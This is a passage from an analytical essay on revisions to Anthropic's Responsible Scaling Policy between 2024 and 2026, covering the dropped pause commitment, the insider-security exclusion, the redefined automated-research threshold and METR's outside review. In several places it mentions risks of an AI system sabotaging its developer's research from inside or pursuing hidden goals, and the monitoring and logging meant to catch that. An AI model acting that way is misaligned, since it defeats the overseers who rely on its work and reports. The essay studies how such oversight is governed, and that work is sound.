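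Anthropic also promised new reports for its decision-makers and more outside advice on its assessments, so the version was not a simple retreat.

Alongside it, Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year and admitted that it had fallen short in four ways. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, though the change arguably required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

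Version 2.0 relaxed two rules that Anthropic had just broken. Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval between tests by three months after missing a deadline by three days. It also dropped the fixed figure for the margin, which it had failed to establish. Learning explains these changes better than temptation does, although they look bad. After a year of running such tests, Anthropic knew things about them that it could not have known in 2023, and other testers can check the complaint that testing every three months produces rushed work. Anthropic was also seven months from first crossing a capability threshold, and nothing suggests that a late test was about to force a pause. Present bias predicts missed deadlines of this kind, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for it.

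The autonomy checkpoint is harder to judge. Anthropic was still building its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, so it could have benefited greatly from removing a threshold that would have required them. If its models were close to the old autonomy threshold, the change avoided a pause, and if they were far from it, the change corrected a mistake. The changelog doesn't include scores that would show how close they were.

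Anthropic also widened the exception for emergencies, but did not include this in its list of notable changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the two wordings. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to invest heavily in persuading the American government to regulate. This provision addressed the collective action problem sixteen months before Anthropic gave that problem as its reason for dropping the pause.

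### March 2025: no more tests written in advance

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the research threshold into AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

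In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its promise to write the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built a model at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels and that the promise added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

The promise would have taken effect with the first ASL-3 model, which was only weeks away. Version 1.0 barred Anthropic from continuing to train such a model without the ASL-4 tests, so finishing them late would have meant a pause. Time inconsistency predicts a change at this point. But Anthropic had also just named the more dangerous abilities that the tests would have had to measure, and its objection to levels would have been equally valid a year earlier. Outsiders mainly lost a deadline for creating the tests.

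### May 2025: the insider exclusion

Version 2.2 amended a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working under the influence of a foreign state. The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

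Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. TIME reported that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published on the day of the release.

Anthropic based its case for the exemption on how it expected harm to occur. For biological weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would use a model without its protections. It considered a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and thought the few employees who could steal them added little risk. For AI R&D-4, it mainly feared that an AI system would sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

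Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected the day after the release. He understood the exemption to cover any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal gangs often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so he doubted a company could be well protected against gangs without being protected against its own staff. Anthropic's employees had also lost a simple check on security, which was to ask themselves how they would steal the weights and complain if the answer was too easy.

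Greenblatt thought Anthropic's reasons were weak too. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that the model could then spread widely. This answers the point about the small number of capable employees well, because one theft can give every novice access to a copy without safeguards. He considered the research argument weaker still. A model that could do the work of a junior researcher would speed up any careless developer or hostile state that obtained it, and ASL-3 security had to be enough for every model below the next threshold.

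Greenblatt's most serious charge was that Anthropic might have been out of compliance with its policy before 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out the biological threshold, and if its security already met the standard, it had little reason to lower the standard that week. He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review might have found a gap that Anthropic covered until the text changed. It might also have decided only after the amendment that the model needed ASL-3, though that would have left barely a week before the release. He added that other developers had weaker security commitments.

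Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, later said that staff had disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed it meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company probably met. His account suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to meet the stricter reading by 22 May, but it does not establish a breach.

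The ASL-3 safeguards met the standard in force when Anthropic activated them on 22 May, but they may not have met the standard of 13 May. If they did not, keeping the old wording would have meant delaying the release or adopting interim measures.

Anthropic did not mention rivals when it explained the amendment, which counts against collective action as an explanation. It did not cite anything new either. A company could have reasoned in October 2024 that novices are more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, so learning explains the amendment's content better than its timing. Companies tend to understand a risk better as the decision nears, and an honest one will sometimes lower a requirement late, but outsiders then have little time to object. Time inconsistency, present bias and a misjudged cost are all consistent with the timing. The weakening was limited, because Anthropic still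 switched on its filters and access controls and restricted how much data could leave its servers, which makes weights harder to steal.

### February 2026: the end of the pause commitment

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. At the launches of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it had warned that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it did not want to rely only on its subjective assessments. Much of what AI R&D-4 required was therefore documentation that Anthropic was already producing. AI R&D-5 and the newer weapons threshold were more demanding because Anthropic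 would need much stronger security for them.

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the entire policy with version 3.0. Amodei and the Board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarised TIME's report. The new version merged the two research thresholds into one, set at the higher level, and removed the general promise to pause.

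| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are late | Anthropic stops training or withholds the model | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Safeguards at higher thresholds | Whatever keeps the risk from Anthropic's models acceptable | Anthropic keeps ASL-3 or better and pursues its roadmap; it recommends stronger measures to the whole industry |
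| Security against theft by states | Part of a future ASL-4 standard | A recommendation to the industry, plus research projects on security at Anthropic |
| Public account of the risk | Reports on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models, and on internal ones that pose significant extra risk |
| Rivals' behaviour | Can excuse weaker safeguards | Can require a delay |

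The recommendations are demanding. At the research threshold, for example, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive could not use the company's models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unless others do. Its own plan at that threshold is to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, check its models for hidden goals, and report on each of these.

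Williams and Freund note that Anthropic lowered no safeguard already in place and appears to have weakened only its promises about future models. That is reassuring about the models on sale in February 2026, but it also means that Anthropic kept the promises it had already done the work to meet and dropped those that still required work. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the text.

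### When rivals decide whether Anthropic waits

The two remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of version 3.0. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match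 it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of three rivals, two careful and one careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and even one careless rival is enough to release it from the other promise. If it were six months ahead, it would have to wait, but only until its lead stopped being significant. A model that helped experts make a weapon far worse than any past pandemic would trigger no delay under the appendix if it could not also transform AI research.

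The burden of proof has moved too. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. This matters most when evidence is poor, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Uncertainty about rivals used to mean keeping the strong safeguards, but under the new wording it usually means carrying on without them.

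Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards these clauses as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both small. He thinks a stricter version, in which Anthropic paused unless it could verify its competitors' safety, might force the company into a costly step that nobody thought wise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to the standard itself because matching the least responsible major rival is not reassuring if that rival is reckless. Williams and Freund view the clause on copying better safeguards more favorably and hope it will encourage developers to compete on safety.

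### The defence of version 3.0

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the change in an interview with TIME. Futurism quoted him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quoted him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced.

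Kaplan denied that this was a U-turn, but on one point it plainly was. He defended continuing if Anthropic was, as thezvi quotes him, "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". In 2023 Anthropic had rejected this same comparison with rivals to prevent a race to the bottom.

Karnofsky gave a longer and more candid defence. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. He is right about the power to revise, but in version 1.0 Anthropic also told readers to expect small revisions and described only an extreme emergency as grounds for a large one.

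His main argument is that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-5 or the newer weapons threshold could have badly damaged Anthropic, because the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the ability, or that safeguards were on schedule. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Anthropic can describe a danger frankly in a Risk Report because no automatic penalty follows.

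Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anybody. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expected a long period in which developers could not prove whether a risk was low or high, and thought a company that paused alone during it would look alarmist while its rivals gained staff and investment.

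The ASL-3 episode partly supports these substantial arguments. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, a target he describes as ambitious but achievable. He saw no comparable urgency over ASL-4, which staff found daunting and abstract. Version 3.0 draws on that experience and replaces distant requirements with a roadmap of nearer goals. The roadmap's weakness, which Williams and Freund see in the new system as a whole, is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

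### The people who relied on the promise

thezvi agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would, and credits it with admitting the change in advance instead of slipping it in before a release. His complaint is that people had acted on the promise. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, dismissed a critic who thought the pause conditions vague, and told him that they were very clear. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, and that they were ready to pause if they could not secure the weights against state-backed hackers. He believes that this won the company goodwill among people who would otherwise have opposed it.

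Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes much of this. He says that the early text and many employees, including him, presented the commitments as far more rigid than they turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism. He thinks the promise played some part in recruitment, though less than an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI forward. He also disclosed that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. In March and May 2025, Anthropic nonetheless repeated its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. The internal discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to make the change, and thezvi reports that the Board approved it only very recently. Still, for about a year the public was relying on a promise that Anthropic's staff were already discussing replacing.

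Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company penalised for having promised it. Under Karnofsky's approach, the credibility cost C in the condition C + H ≥ D would be very small whenever the developer had a respectable argument. An intelligent company can nearly always find one, so Habryka's position is sounder if promises are to influence behaviour. Karnofsky would reply that a heavy penalty also deters good corrections, and he says this revision took a year of hard work as it was.

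Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but reached a mixed verdict. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception when it became painful, or drop it openly and add other measures, and they prefer the last option. They also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or Board approval before releasing models above a certain ability. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes from TIME, worried that without a clear tripwire, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

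### What the evidence says about motive

Present bias is the least convincing explanation of version 3.0. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and a year of drafting does not look like an impulsive response to a deadline.

Anthropic's official explanation for the rewrite is a collective action problem. But Karnofsky said the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also thought the poor prospects for regulation were not new. Competition clearly mattered to the decision, but it was not new either, and the October 2024 exception already covered it. Williams and Freund add that a company should campaign harder for strong regulation if it believes its own diagnosis.

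Learning explains much of the change. Anthropic could hardly have known in 2023 how long the uncertainty over biological risk would last, or how its staff would respond to distant requirements. The new duty to report on internal models also tightens the policy, which fits a company correcting it in both directions. But learning does not explain the main deletion. Karnofsky says that when he first promoted such policies, he already believed that keeping weights safe from states would be infeasible if powerful AI came soon. He thought it worth aiming for anyway and expected people to work something out later. He was surprised by how firm a commitment everyone took it to be.

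His account of the months before the rewrite resembles the calculation that makes amending tempting. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the expensive thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required security by then without a pause or near-pause that might last years. He also argued against waiting until the last possible moment, which might come fairly soon, because a change made then would send a much worse signal.

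Anthropic may have misjudged how burdensome its commitments would be, which would explain the amendments almost as well as time inconsistency does. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he foreseen how people would treat it, and Thomas now thinks the original approach was a bad way to set safety policy. Such regret points to an honest mistake. The evidence for a mistake would be stronger if Anthropic kept the less demanding promises of version 3.0 as its models neared the research threshold, without redefining the threshold or adding exceptions.

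## Checking how Anthropic's automated-research threshold was redefined and met

Anthropic redefined the threshold twice in the four and a half months after it published version 3.0, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic may have kept changing the threshold because it was about to meet it, or it may have written a vague definition and noticed the faults only when it had to apply it. To tell which, we need to know how the new wording changed the threshold, how fast Anthropic's models were improving that summer, and what the company stood to lose by admitting that it had met the threshold.

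### Three baselines for one doubling

AI meets the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or if it dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic interprets as doubling the usual rate. Replacement was not close in 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. So the question was whether progress had doubled, which depends on the rate Anthropic compares it with.

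Anthropic has used three baselines for its automated-research threshold. In February the baseline was the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. From 2 April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) used the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research. Since 8 July, under version 3.4, progress has had to be double both that expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.

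Anthropic explains in a footnote what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses and makes its methods three times as efficient. The gains multiply, so the year's progress equals a ninefold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9× effective scaleup. A developer moving at double the rate would make two years of this progress in one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81× rather than 18×.

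Anthropic warns that doubling overall progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers mostly improve methods. By Anthropic's numbers, methods normally become three times as efficient in a year, and computing power also triples. If researchers improved methods at twice the usual pace, methods would become nine times as efficient in a year while computing power still tripled. The total gain would be 27×, or a year and a half of normal progress. Doubling overall progress requires a gain of 81×. With the usual growth in computing power, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' improvement in one. Doubling overall progress is a demanding test under any of the three baselines.

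### What the July definition leaves out

The table shows how the April and July definitions treat four invented cases. Progress is measured in points per year on some index of ability, and the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help was 10 points per year.

| Case | Rate without AI's help | Actual rate | Against the rate without AI | Against the fastest earlier rate | Doubled, April | Doubled, July |
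|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cancels out a slowdown | 5 | 10 | 2× | 1× | Yes | No |
| AI more than makes up for a slowdown | 5 | 19 | 3.8× | 1.9× | Yes | No |
| AI alone speeds up progress | 10 | 20 | 2× | 2× | Yes | Yes |
| AI and other causes speed it up | 12 | 20 | 1.7× | 2× | No | No |

Anthropic gave the first case as its reason for the July change. If progress would have halved without AI but holds steady with it, AI has made progress twice as fast as it would have been, but progress is not accelerating. The company argued that the steady trend might well continue, with gains from AI offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever-increasing speed, but said this start "has proven difficult to operationalize".

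That is a fair objection to the April definition. If progress holds steady, governments and safety researchers have as long to respond to each new ability as they had before. Outsiders could also check a historical baseline more easily, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without its own models. The July change partly reversed April's widening of the definition. A model that only kept progress at its old pace would not have compressed two years' worth into one, so it would probably have failed the February test too.

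A sceptic could answer that a slowdown may end. Suppose a shortage of chips had halved progress and AI had doubled it back to its earlier rate. When new data centres opened, the rate would double with no warning, though AI would have been contributing as much all along. The risks of relying on AI for research also depend on how much of the work it does. If AI is responsible for half of a company's progress, a model that secretly sabotaged that work could do great damage whether or not overall progress was speeding up. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so the policy still covered that risk after the July change.

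The second case is harder to defend, because AI makes progress nearly four times as fast as it would otherwise have been and the overall pace is 90 per cent above the old record, yet the July test is still not met. Anthropic needed to exclude a plateau, but it could have done so by requiring progress to be clearly faster than before, rather than twice as fast on both measures.

Anthropic also changed a smaller phrase in July. The April definition counted a doubling only if continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while the July definition requires that it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". Almost any doubling could lead to further acceleration, but a company can reasonably dispute whether it is likely to. Anthropic's changelog discusses the baseline at length but does not mention this change.

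Its account of the April revision was also uneven. It called the changes "mostly clarificatory" and said it did not regard them as significant, then acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it applied this threshold. A reader who stopped at the first statement would have missed that the baseline had changed completely.

In May, with version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. This revision looks more like learning than the July change does, because it raised the capability a model needs to reach the threshold while lowering the required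 severity of the weapon.

### A firm answer in public and a doubtful one in private

Anthropic had to apply the new definition almost at once. Its regular Risk Reports describe the dangers its models pose and discuss whether any model has crossed a threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the second report came out on 14 August. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blogger found it noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best tests could no longer tell strong models apart.

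Under another July change, a Risk Report need only cover models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic chose the earliest date allowed, 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. The rule probably left out little. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which finished training in July. The next unreleased system, Model 3, finished in August or September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

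In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a more hesitant private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

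If Brinsa describes the private estimate accurately, Anthropic's public answer was defensible but misleading. Anthropic did believe that the factor was probably below two, but a reader of the public version would have concluded that the company was well below the threshold, when its own staff thought it might already have crossed it. According to ETV Bharat, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

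The definition also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, not only one it has observed. Neither the April nor the July version specifies how far ahead the company should look. With an estimate just below two and AI taking on more of the research each month, it was natural in August to expect a doubling within the year. Anthropic did not declare the threshold met on that ground until November. A time limit on the expectation, such as six months, would have made the August answer much easier to dispute.

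Another July change reduced the number of employees who could notice such a gap. Until then, all regular-clearance staff were to see the full Risk Report. Anthropic now promises to show it to at least 200 people and gives everyone else a lightly redacted copy. Its reasons, that some of the material is very sensitive and that the company has grown, are plausible. But Anthropic relies on internal readers to raise concerns about what the public version omits.

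### What METR could see and what it could publish

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and efficiency, internal surveys and forecasts, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and free use of them.

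Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In the public version of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

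Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable, since showing others how to speed up AI research would probably leave everyone less time to prepare. But it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

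Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on it at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

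That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it reflects only doubt about each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumptions about task difficulty, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, so anyone who tracks only public releases would miss part of the acceleration.

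Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If it is even partly true, it illustrates the warning in Anthropic's footnote, because models were improving only about twice as fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. In Anthropic's 9× illustration, doubling overall progress without more computing power than usual would require methods to improve three times as fast. Benchmark scores need not follow that arithmetic exactly, but it gives a sense of the size of the change METR described. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and said it might have missed one.

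### Whether the July change altered the answer

METR published a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), on the same day as the August report. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it "plausible" that they had crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, but did not say that they had. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the project, went further and wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

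METR's estimates for October don't support the simple explanation that Anthropic changed the definition on 8 July to avoid a crossing on 15 July. Brinsa reports that METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress had doubled from 10 to 20 points a year, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10, and progress without AI would have been 12 points a year. This is the last case in the table, where progress is double the old rate but only 1.7 times the rate without AI. It therefore doesn't meet the comparison that Anthropic introduced in April, but it does meet the one added in July.

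On these figures, Anthropic could have said that AI had not doubled its progress even without the new baseline in the July clause. The calculation is rough, because the 80 per cent is a guess and METR's staff disagreed about the total. The rate of progress without AI might also have been falling in July, in which case the new clause could have been decisive. But the charge that Anthropic escaped by adding a baseline needs evidence that the baseline mattered, and the best public figures are evidence that it did not.

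The July change from "could" to "seems likely" more plausibly affected the result. METR saw "a significant risk" that further progress could lead to even faster acceleration. That conclusion clearly satisfies the April wording but may not satisfy the July wording, since a significant risk may be well below likely. To know whether the July revision changed the result, an analyst would need Anthropic's August estimate under both definitions, clause by clause.

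### What crossing the threshold required

Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling, so the company could base its November statement to investors on what it expected of future models. METR's findings, published the same month, made a denial harder to defend. Because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, preparing to sell shares to the public also gave Anthropic a legal incentive to disclose, which its safety framework alone did not provide.

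Once Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold, it has promised to take several steps:

| Step | What Anthropic promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Fund and finish ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers | None |
| Monitoring | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | None |
| Testing safeguards | Build an internal team that finds more ways around its filters than outside participants in its reward programme do | None |
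| Analysis | Publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater research risks than those it has already analysed | 30 days after Anthropic determines this |
| Outside review | Have at least one outside expert review any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers such a model | It asks for comments within 30 days |

The 30 days for an analysis start when Anthropic makes its own decision about the model, and Anthropic can use the model internally before then.

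At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American think tank, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. At that level, even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to steal a model.

None of the listed steps stops training. Only the two promises about competitors could do that, and the one most likely to apply depends on Anthropic having a clear lead. OpenAI, a competitor, aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. That target date is poor evidence that Anthropic leads by more than a year, because OpenAI's own research could double in speed much sooner. Anthropic's chief executive considered the leading companies only a few months apart, so Anthropic could easily argue that the promise did not apply.

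The law may not add much here. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes a complaint from policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate framework Anthropic uses for legal compliance has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, the framework doesn't constrain the use of AI that this threshold concerns, since a company can speed up its own research with models it never releases.

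The six-week delay to pre-training and the transfer of staff to safety work were therefore largely Anthropic's own choice. The policy anticipates such steps. Since April, Anthropic has said that it may consider pausing even when its promises about competitors do not apply, and the July text says it "would strongly consider" doing so to improve safety. On 5 November, McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its acceleration and where it stood against the policy.

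### Correction or evasion

The case for evasion rests on the direction and timing of the July edits to the acceleration test. Both edits made the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made them five weeks before it had to tell the public whether its models had reached it. The reason it gave, the plateau, needed no new evidence and could have been raised in April. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He wants companies to honour thresholds even then, since otherwise their staff decide after the fact which crossings count.

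METR's finding that the risk was low makes this a good test of his rule. If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold in July, the company would only have had to publish more and start some security projects. It could also have shown that it applied its definitions even when the result was unwelcome. Instead, it gave the public a firmer denial than its private estimate supported.

The timing also has an innocent explanation. People find the faults in a definition when they have to apply it, and in July Anthropic was preparing a report that depended on this one. Outsiders had also been pressing the company about it. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the February report's section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. A company in this position would re-examine its definition even if it had no wish to escape it.

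The strongest evidence against evasion is that Anthropic had little to evade. By July, it had already removed its general promise to pause, so D, the delay that a crossing would force in the earlier model, was close to zero. Anthropic therefore had little temptation to redefine the threshold. A crossing still meant embarrassment, some extra work, and perhaps closer attention from regulators and investors shortly before a stock-market listing, but these burdens were much smaller than stopping training.

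Anthropic also allowed METR to do an outside review that its policy didn't require. The policy requires one only when a redacted report covers a model that Anthropic says has crossed the threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In August the company said none had crossed it. McCandlish says Anthropic began the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic then used its control over the text to remove evidence, but it left in METR's conclusions that the public report understated the acceleration and that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. A company trying to hide a crossing would have avoided the review or found a reason to cut those conclusions.

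This partly supports Karnofsky's argument that Anthropic would be more candid once crossing a threshold no longer triggered an automatic penalty. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, but the disclosure came late and first reached the public through METR and investors. Anthropic's published estimate in August still fell short of the threshold, nearly six months after the penalty had ended.

Anthropic's voluntary delay was expensive, which suggests that it places some value on going slowly. In the earlier terms, the harm it hoped to avoid and any goodwill it expected outweighed six weeks of lost time. This does not show that it would accept a delay of six months. If a model dramatically accelerated AI research, the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to wait until its security could withstand far stronger attackers, which Karnofsky thought might take years. Anthropic chose the length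 of the 2026 delay itself, and it can shorten the delay without amending its policy or breaking a promise.

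## Checking OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

One company's record cannot show whether developers in general loosen their safety frameworks as their models approach capability thresholds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have each published at least two versions of their frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta explain their changes more briefly than Anthropic does, and xAI does not explain its changes, so an outsider has to compare the texts.

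*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares twelve revisions at seven companies. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, listed every commitment in the older text, looked for its counterpart in the newer one, and recorded whether it had been strengthened, weakened or removed. The dates come from the developers' documents and announcements, or from archived copies of them.

| Revision | Date of the new text | Commitments in the old text | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Added |
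|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 41 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 33 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 39 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| xAI, first draft to second | 20 February 2025 | 42 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, second draft to full version | 20 August 2025 | 42 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
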